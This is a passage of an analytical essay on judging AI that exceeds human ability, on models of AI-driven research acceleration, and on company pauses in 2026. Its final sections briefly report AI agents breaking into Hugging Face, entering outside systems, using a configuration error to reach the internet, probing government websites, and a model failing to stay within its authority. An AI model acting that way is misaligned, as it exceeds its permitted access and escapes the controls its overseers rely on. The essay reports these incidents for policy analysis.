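Contests between machines need no answer key, which is why chess engines could still be rated after they passed the human champion. The method works for any task with a winner, but it measures only which machine is better, so researchers still need an outside standard to tell whether the winners have improved at anything people care about.

Practical results can provide a standard for judging work better than people's own. Genewein and colleagues mention AI systems that have produced faster methods for multiplying matrices, improved circuits in working chips, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system. A program that runs 20% faster is better even if no one understands why. But such results often depend on how much money and human help went into them, and companies seldom announce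 their failures.

A solution to an open problem in mathematics can be clearly judged right or wrong, and it succeeds where everyone who tried before has failed. But a problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts that the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online list of Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

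Real successes are also hard to interpret without knowing about the failures. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints that AI companies often don't disclose how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost or how much people helped. To fix this, they and Epoch built a test from 68 of the most interesting and difficult problems on Bloom's list, all unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each problem and must stop after spending $300 or working for 72 hours. It has to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, without internet access or human help.

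In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), only one of the five models, a pre-release version of Astra, solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two (3%), then three more in less systematic attempts with larger budgets.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
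| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The successful attempts cost little, but with the failures included the total was more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The test may understate what the models can do, because a model has to write its proof in Lean as well as find it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures with an 18-page argument in ordinary language, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

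In the roughly three months to 29 October, people or AI systems solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release of OpenAI's results earlier that month. As recently as August, Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this quality.

Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a notoriously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, rather than by a deep new idea, and that experts may need a long time to tell which it was. The number of solved problems therefore shows that AI has gone beyond what people had achieved, but not whether it has passed the abstraction barrier.

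### OpenAI's manuscripts and the proofs that followed

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced a publishable result for roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and says another 27% settle special cases.

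The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at the end of November, the same share that Leech and colleagues had given on 10 October. Leech and colleagues wrote then that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

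Nobody appears to have checked the whole collection independently. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one with a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some papers are hard for anyone to check. One mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said he would have binned it as a journal editor, according to a colleague's account in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

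Careful human refereeing is possible but slow. First Proof is a project that tests AI on problems its organisers have solved but not published. In its second round, 30 experts reviewed 39 AI-written proofs, with two or three referees for each. With the same number of referees per manuscript, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need about 1,400 to 2,200 expert reports.

Outsiders have looked harder at a few larger claims that OpenAI announced separately:

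- **Navier–Stokes.** In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of this Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks that the Lean version is nevertheless a valid solution.
- **Yang–Mills.** In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically sound, which is half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists, whom OpenAI had chosen, confirmed in November that the Lean code addressed the right question. They said of the 1,147-page written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.
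- **The Exponential Time Hypothesis.** OpenAI also claimed in October to have disproved this widely used assumption about how long certain computations must take. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* names three computer scientists who were to lead an outside review.

The most famous result came from Anthropic, whose mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several proof checkers had accepted every step, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

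This is about as far above ordinary human ability as a test in mathematics can get, and the checkers took no more than a day to check a proof that people will need months to understand. The best mathematicians may still be capable of such a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, and they are still working through it. The result also doesn't show what Claude could have done alone, because it worked with Alpöge, who is an expert.

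It also does not show how AI is progressing on work that no program can check. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. The evaluation problem would produce this pattern, but so would developers putting most of their effort into mathematics and code. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to see how well models plan when developers try equally hard to train them on planning, using the best human judges they can find.

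## Whether AI research would slow down or speed up at parity

Better training data and better ways to judge AI's work have to come from research, and people still direct most AI research. But AI systems already help to build their successors, which forklifts never did. The human level therefore matters for AI in a way it didn't for lifting, because somewhere near that level AI systems could take over the work of improving AI.

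### Builders at their own level

In an online discussion of Chalmers's argument, one commenter questioned the common remark that AI has no reason to stop at exactly the human level. The commenter noted that human-level minds are building AI, and that progress might get slower and slower as machines approach their builders' level. If Martians were building AI, their progress might slow near the Martian level, although that level would mean nothing to anyone else. The commenter did not strongly believe that our progress would slow near the human level, but thought this reasoning made it a less arbitrary place for a slowdown.

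The argument for a pause at parity needs a reason why minds would find it especially hard to improve on minds as able as their own. Designers can improve a system they don't fully understand, so it wouldn't be enough to show that nobody can fully understand a mind as complex as their own. Developers of language models understand little of what goes on inside a trained network, but they improve it by changing the data, the training method or the amount of computing power and testing the result. Chess programmers likewise built engines that found moves the programmers could never have found themselves.

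The people who build AI are also much more capable than "the human level" usually implies. Large teams of specialists build the leading systems, drawing on the work of a whole research field. If progress slowed when AI matched their collective ability, AI would already be far above the median person and much of the way to ASI.

The builders' level also does not stay fixed once AI systems join them. If researchers at the human level, human or artificial, can make something slightly better at research than they are, the next round of work starts from a higher level. The commenter suggests that an AI of any level might also slow down as its successor approached that AI's level. This would hold AI at parity only if builders could not get past their own level at all, and chess engines show that some builders can.

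### Ideas that get harder to find

Research might also slow down because the subject gets harder, whoever does the work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the density of components on computer chips about every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry falls by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years. Bloom and colleagues conclude that exponential growth continued only because research effort rose enough to offset the decline in productivity.

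Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects to the word "harder". By its count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add about 32 million times as many components to the same area as the first one did. Each researcher now contributes one-eighteenth as much to each doubling as in the early 1970s, but adds nearly two million times as many components. For AI, counting doublings is more useful, because scores on broad measures of ability tend to rise by similar amounts each time effective compute grows tenfold.

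Genewein and colleagues accept that AI research probably gets harder too, but point out that artificial researchers would be much easier to add than human ones. The chip industry took about four decades to increase its research workforce 18-fold. A company with an AI system that could do research might run 20 times as many copies within hours, by taking computers from other work, or within weeks, by installing new ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, running 18 times as many copies at the same cost takes about 15 months. But part of that growth comes from higher spending. Better chips and algorithms alone multiply effective compute by about 4.5 a year, so the same increase in copies would take nearly two years.

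*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes a similar argument about research in general. It estimates that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. Suppose that people supply 100 units of research labour, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies 1 unit, growing tenfold a year. The total rises by only 13% in the first year, because AI still contributes so little, but by 83% in the second year and more than fivefold in the third. Total growth accelerates because AI, while still growing at the same rate, goes from a small share of the total to nearly all of it.

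AI could come to supply as much research labour as all people combined before or after parity, the point at which one AI system matches one researcher. Weaker systems can already do parts of the work, so some of the extra labour arrives before parity.

### A model with both effects

A standard formula from the economics of innovation combines the two effects. Let *A* be AI ability and *L* the amount of research labour. Then:

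growth rate of *A* = *c* × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *c* is a constant. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once ability has quadrupled, the same researchers produce half the growth rate.

Growth stays steady if *L*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β. For chips, *A* rose by a factor of 2^25 while *L* rose by a factor of 18. Since 2^25 to the power of one sixth is about 18, β was only about a sixth of λ. Ideas got harder to find, but much more slowly than chips got denser. That ratio doesn't carry over to AI. Ability has no natural unit like components per square millimetre, so the exponents depend on how we measure it.

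*A* can stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Once AI does all the research, *L* therefore grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). If λ − β is −0.5, the rate falls to 71% of its previous value, so if the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 12/0.71, or about 17 months.

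| λ − β | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 75 years |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 years 4 months |

Even in the first row, progress never stops, but it slows so much that someone watching for 20 years might call it a plateau. The last row shows hyperbolic growth, in which infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. Genewein and colleagues cite the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. A short burst requires a much weaker assumption, and three or four doublings at the last row's rate would already be a dramatic change.

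In the formula, the only thing that changes at the human level is who supplies *L*. With a fixed human workforce, the growth rate would vary as *A*^(−β), which is always worse than *A*^(λ−β), so on this model automating research speeds up progress compared with having the same number of people do it forever. But progress might not speed up compared with the recent past, when the human workforce was growing quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. AI labour would have to make up for the end of that hiring before progress sped up.

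### Which row fits AI

λ − β is positive if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and negative if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the ratio by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. According to one 2024 estimate, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Research effort also seems to have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1, as in the middle row. But in another estimate, efficiency grows tenfold each year, which would raise the ratio to 2.1.

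*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives almost the same central figure, 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. All three rows of the table are therefore compatible with the evidence.

Tadepalli also rejects the assumption that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The alternative model divides research into many tasks. As AI becomes more capable, it can do more of these tasks, and as it becomes more efficient, it can do more work with the same computers. Research speeds up permanently only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

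As long as some research tasks still need people, those tasks limit total output. With Tadepalli's value for how poorly tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise research output only about sixfold, while on 90% of the tasks it would raise output about 370-fold. The last few tasks that AI cannot do therefore matter a great deal, and if AI's abilities are uneven, the acceleration could be delayed until long after AI has matched people on average. More capable AI isn't enough by itself either, because a fixed stock of computers has to do more kinds of work and can do less of each.

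To estimate how fast capability improves, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons, which doubled every four to seven months, with data on how long research and software tasks take people. The resulting central estimate for capability is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, although the range again extends below it. In 49% of simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, AI progress kept accelerating with no growth in computing power or human labour. That share was zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The 49% reflects uncertainty about a few inputs to one model, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that such an acceleration will happen.

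### Computing power for experiments

Neither the simple formula nor Tadepalli's model includes the computing power needed to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, while the final training of its models used 10%. If a million AI researchers had to share the computers that a thousand people had used, they might spend nearly all their time waiting for results.

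Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which a company tends to increase its computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. When computing power is scarce, extra labour can largely make up for it if the elasticity is above 1, but eventually stops helping if the elasticity is below 1.

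The basic calculation gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour is a good substitute for computing. A second calculation replaces computing with the number of experiments that a company could afford at close to the size of the leading models, since a trick that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The elasticity then falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour and experiments are needed in fixed proportions. The results differ because computing became much cheaper compared with wages, while the leading models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

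If the first figure is right, the growth model needs no change. If the second is right, AI labour soon stops adding anything, and the growth rate varies as *A*^(−β) again. Each doubling would then take longer than the last unless ideas got easier to find. With β at 0.5, the doublings would take 12, 17 and 24 months, as in the first row of the table.

There is no good way to choose between the two. The first calculation has better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it described research correctly, taking the size of models into account should not have changed the answer. They have only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and they had to assume that every company's computing power for research was a third of its computing power for training in every year. AI researchers might get around the limit by choosing experiments more carefully or by learning to predict the behaviour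 of large models from small ones. Experiments on physical hardware, such as new chips, would still be slow.

### Signs of acceleration inside AI companies

Cunningham and colleagues offer a test that avoids some of these unknowns. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72, so one more point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. Their estimates suggest that research effort and algorithmic efficiency grow in step. If so, AI progress can keep accelerating by itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

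They compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), well short of the 15% threshold.

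Even 9% a point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and METR's 2026 survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The top of that range, a doubling over 16 points, would be just over 4% a point. Labour is also only one input to research, and one estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour made up a third of the inputs to research, a fourfold gain in labour would raise total research output by about 60%, or 3% a point over the same 16 points.

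Other company figures have risen faster but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code measure activity, and some of the extra code may do little for the next model. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which could mean that it started from almost nothing. A more relevant test compared decisions about what to do next in AI research. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. The test measures judgement, which people often say will be the hardest part of research for AI to take over, but the result comes from Anthropic, which sells the model.

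Independent results are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which reviewers rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones, though highly rated ideas can still fail when someone tries them. They also cite a 2026 account of four attempts to have AI carry out research on its own, in which the AI showed weaknesses in both judgement and execution.

The evidence is therefore against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, at least on average since early 2025. It is less informative about the most recent models, because the benefit per point has been growing. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they do not rule out AI reaching the threshold soon.

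### Acceleration without parity

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, argues that the threshold is not tied to any particular level of ability. His measure resembles the reproduction number of an epidemic, the number of people each patient infects. He divides the extra research productivity from an improvement in AI by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems, while below 1 the effect dies away. AI could pass this threshold while still worse than people at most things, or still be below it long after parity because companies were slow to check and use what AI researchers produced.

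Fast progress doesn't prove that the number is above 1, because a large rise in spending can speed up progress without making it feed on itself. A process just past the threshold can also look like ordinary growth for some time. The length of a development cycle limits the speed of progress too. If the number is 2 and a new generation of AI takes six months to develop, test and put to work, an advantage can double at most once every six months, however many AI researchers a company has.

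Companies also learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's. Neither would keep accelerating alone, but both would together, because their combined number is 1.1.

An acceleration may not last, because AI will help with some parts of research more than others. Suppose training a model has two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI makes the first step ten times as efficient. The total falls from $100 million to $55 million. Even if the first step became free, the total would not fall below $50 million until someone improved the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", particularly in work that a program can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster. They also think work that is harder to judge could speed up less.

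### Money, chips and power

Some limits on AI progress don't depend on who does the research. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, an industry that spent $500 billion in one year would spend nearly $20 trillion four years later, more than half of everything the United States produces in a year. Spending growth has to slow down, whatever AI can do by then.

The effect would be noticeable but not a standstill. Without growth in spending, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 11-fold. At 15 points per tenfold increase, AI would gain about 10 points a year on the Epoch index instead of 16. This assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same pace, which they might not. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many better algorithms pay off mainly in larger training runs. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula:

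ability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*

Here *T* is the computing power used for training. If *A* and *T* are both 100, ability is 10,000. Raising only *A* to 1,000 leaves ability unchanged, but raising both to 1,000 brings it to a million. In that case, even brilliant AI researchers would make no further progress without new computers.

Computers also need power stations, factories and sites, and better software cannot produce these quickly. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding argues that hardware production and energy would soon become the bottleneck if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on software. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out in 2010 that Intel already had a feedback loop in which its faster chips helped its engineers design still faster ones. Yet the company's growth slowed as it got larger.

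Intel illustrates a feedback loop too weak to run away, but it is a poor example of automated research because its computers never replaced its designers, so its research workforce didn't grow in proportion to the speed of its chips. Vinding adds that most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40% of the highest efficiency that physics allows, so they can double it only once or twice more. This does limit the supply of energy, but it applies much less to computer chips, which still use far more energy per operation than the physical minimum.

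Such limits could slow progress near parity by coincidence. Genewein and colleagues think human-level AI may come within reach in the next decade or sooner, and that current methods might reach their limits by the end of this decade.

Parity could also loosen the limit on money. A system that can do an expert's work can earn an expert's fees, which can pay for more computers. Cunningham and colleagues use a framework by Tom Davidson and colleagues to add such economic loops to the research loop. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. At 9% a point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to add more than about 0.4. Nobody has measured the economic loops well. They also work more slowly than the research loop, because a company has to earn or borrow the money and then build the data centre. Customers also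 compete with researchers for chips.

### How long the interval might last

Forecasters have said more about when AI will reach the human level than about how long it will take to go far beyond it. On Metaculus, for example, forecasters predict when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". In February 2025 their median answer was mid-2030, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. That forecast is compatible with any interval between parity and AI far beyond the human level.

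Cunningham and colleagues cite two forecasts about the speed of AI research. In a small study published in August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster said 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that some AI system will be powerful enough to "autonomously build its own successor" by the end of 2028. These forecasts differ less than they appear to, because a system could be able to build its successor without tripling the pace of progress. Clark also made his forecast after nine more months of rapid improvement.

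The commenter who imagined the Martians made a rare forecast about a long stay at parity, giving a probability of under 20% that the best AI systems would remain at roughly the human level for at least 50 years. "Roughly the human level" meant able to solve any problem, apart from those in human relationships, that every person with an IQ of 80 or more can solve, but not better than everyone at every task. That range is so wide that a system could be superhuman at mathematics and still fall within it if it was worse than the best people at one other task.

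Burtsev's model shows how much the interval depends on feedback. He puts today's AI at 0 on a scale of ability and the limit of current methods at 1, with AGI at 0.5 and ASI at 0.8. These positions are illustrations, not estimates. Progress gets harder as ability *x* approaches the limit:

speed of progress = *r* × (1 − *x*)²

Here *r* is the basic productivity of research. Without help from AI, the step from AGI to ASI takes three times as long as the step from today to AGI. If AGI were four years away, ASI would follow 12 years later.

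If AI's help multiplies the speed by e^(6*x*), where 6 is an invented value for the strength of feedback, and improvements take effect at once, the step from AGI to ASI takes less than a quarter as long as the step to AGI. If AGI were again four years away, ASI would follow it within a year. Progress is fastest at 0.67, between AGI and ASI, and then slows because the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's help.

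The answer also depends on where the thresholds are. If ASI is at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the interval without feedback is eight times as long as the time to AGI.

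## Pauses by decision

The no-stopping claim is about natural limits, so someone can accept it and still want AI to stop at the human level. Many countries forbid cloning people, for example, although biologists have cloned other mammals since the 1990s. A law or a company's decision could hold AI back in the same way, even if more capable systems were possible.

### Aguirre's gates

In the March 2025 version of *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that human intelligence is "by no means a limit", but he wants people to "close the gates" to machines that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. He defines AGI as this combination. His definition is much stricter than matching the median person, so his stopping line lies near the top of the human range.

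A system with only one or two of the three properties counts as "Tool AI", and Aguirre wants more of it. He would allow AlphaFold, despite its superhuman skill with proteins, because it does one job and doesn't act on its own. Under his plan, machines could go well past the human level on many separate tasks, as long as no machine combined all three properties.

Aguirre proposes four measures. Governments would first require companies to measure and report the computing power they use to train and run AI. They would then set hard caps on computing power for both uses, enforced partly through security features built into the chips. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make specialised AI hardware. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. Developers of more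 limited systems would have some legal protection. Finally, the rules would get stricter as systems became more dangerous, and developers of the most capable systems would have to give extensive safety guarantees before building them.

A fixed cap on computing power would slow AI progress without stopping it, because algorithms keep improving. If they become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the largest legal training run in five years would achieve as much as one using 243 times the computing power today. The score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would still rise by about 7 points a year instead of 16, or by less if many of the better algorithms help only in larger runs. To hold AI at one level, regulators would have to cut the cap by about two-thirds every year, and each cut would bring more computers within the rules and make inspection harder. The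 liability rules and the tiers don't have this problem, but they work only if someone can tell how capable a system is.

Aguirre proposes a plateau of unstated length, not a permanent limit. He allows that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it understands them well enough and can govern them.

### Rivals and lost benefits

The usual objection to a deliberate pause is that whoever stops first loses too much. Suppose two companies would both rather wait together than rush together, but each gains most by rushing while the other waits and loses most by waiting alone. Each then does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush. The same reasoning applies to countries.

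Aguirre agrees that this is the situation. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, he lists four ways such a race can end:

- An agreement or an outside force stops it.
- One side wins and stops the others.
- The rivals destroy one another's ability to race.
- They all reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He thinks the second would probably lead to war, because a nuclear-armed country that saw a rival about to win would have every reason to attack. In the fourth, he thinks people would lose control to the machines. A government can stop a race between companies in its own country, but he concedes that stopping one between countries would take unprecedented cooperation. His argument gives countries a strong reason to want an agreement, but no reason to stop without one.

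Much depends on his claim that developers have no idea how to make advanced AI reliably obedient. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His company sells AI, so his confidence deserves some caution, but he has been more willing than most executives to describe the dangers.

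The benefits Amodei has in mind are mainly medical. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a year's delay would lead to a great many deaths. Aguirre answers that tools could provide most of what people want from AI, including medical discoveries, and AlphaFold is some evidence for this. It is not known whether tools would find cures nearly as fast as general systems that ran whole research programmes on their own. If they were much slower, Aguirre's plan would do far more harm.

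Amodei favors slowing, or "pacing", the development of the most advanced models while restricting chip exports to China, so that the slowdown doesn't hand the lead to a rival. A country that is a year ahead can delay by at most a year before it falls behind, unless its rivals slow down too.

Competition law is another obstacle. A court might treat an agreement between rival companies to slow down as a cartel, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a Chinese-language article on the companies' proposals. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law that required everyone to slow down would avoid this problem.

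### August to October 2026

The pauses of 2026 began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI kept working towards the release of GPT-6 Astra, and the first customers got access on 3 September.

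Anthropic's models had also entered outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A training environment is a simulated workplace or computer system in which a model practises tasks, so the company could pause some and keep training in others.

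It was hard to tell from outside whether development had paused. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in August that the most advanced development seemed "sort of paused", and compared it to a motor race in which the drivers have to follow a safety car. He noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down, although the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before wide release.

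The idea of pacing was already circulating when Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, and the essay links to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the essay's appearance. Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of badly behaved agents might do if they were more capable.

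He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models are capable enough to deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can now study these problems directly. He would like an extra year or two for that work before AI reaches critical levels of ability. His plan has three steps:

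1. Independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
3. Those governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Pacing, he writes, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

OpenAI's next pause did halt training and testing of its most capable models. It began on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Some AI work continued, as teams of agents spent part of the pause trying to break out of their restricted environments so that engineers could find and repair weak points. This work revealed several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI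 resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the suspended models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

The pause therefore ended more than two months ago. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. For the three weeks before that, anyone relying on public statements would have thought training was still suspended. Outsiders can't check a promise to pause if they can't tell whether a pause has ended, and the main purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators is to make such promises checkable.

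During the September pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests. Shelving a release doesn't by itself prevent a company from using the model in research, so the best public model may stop improving while a company's best internal model keeps improving.

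The US government declined to slow AI development. On 29 September, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside audits. The government also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to China. These measures could make development safer, but none limits its speed.

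### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limit

The longest pause so far is still under way. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company needed time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that he called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

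Smaller research projects have continued during the delay, which Anthropic will extend if its safeguards aren't good enough by January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic still released two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, when pretraining of the next model was originally due to start.

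Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it will not use the model for research to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants a law requiring a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, for any model that is much more capable than earlier ones. If a new generation takes six months, a 14-day wait makes the cycle about 8% longer and a 90-day wait makes it about 50% longer. With the 90-day wait, five years would contain fewer than seven generations instead of ten. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

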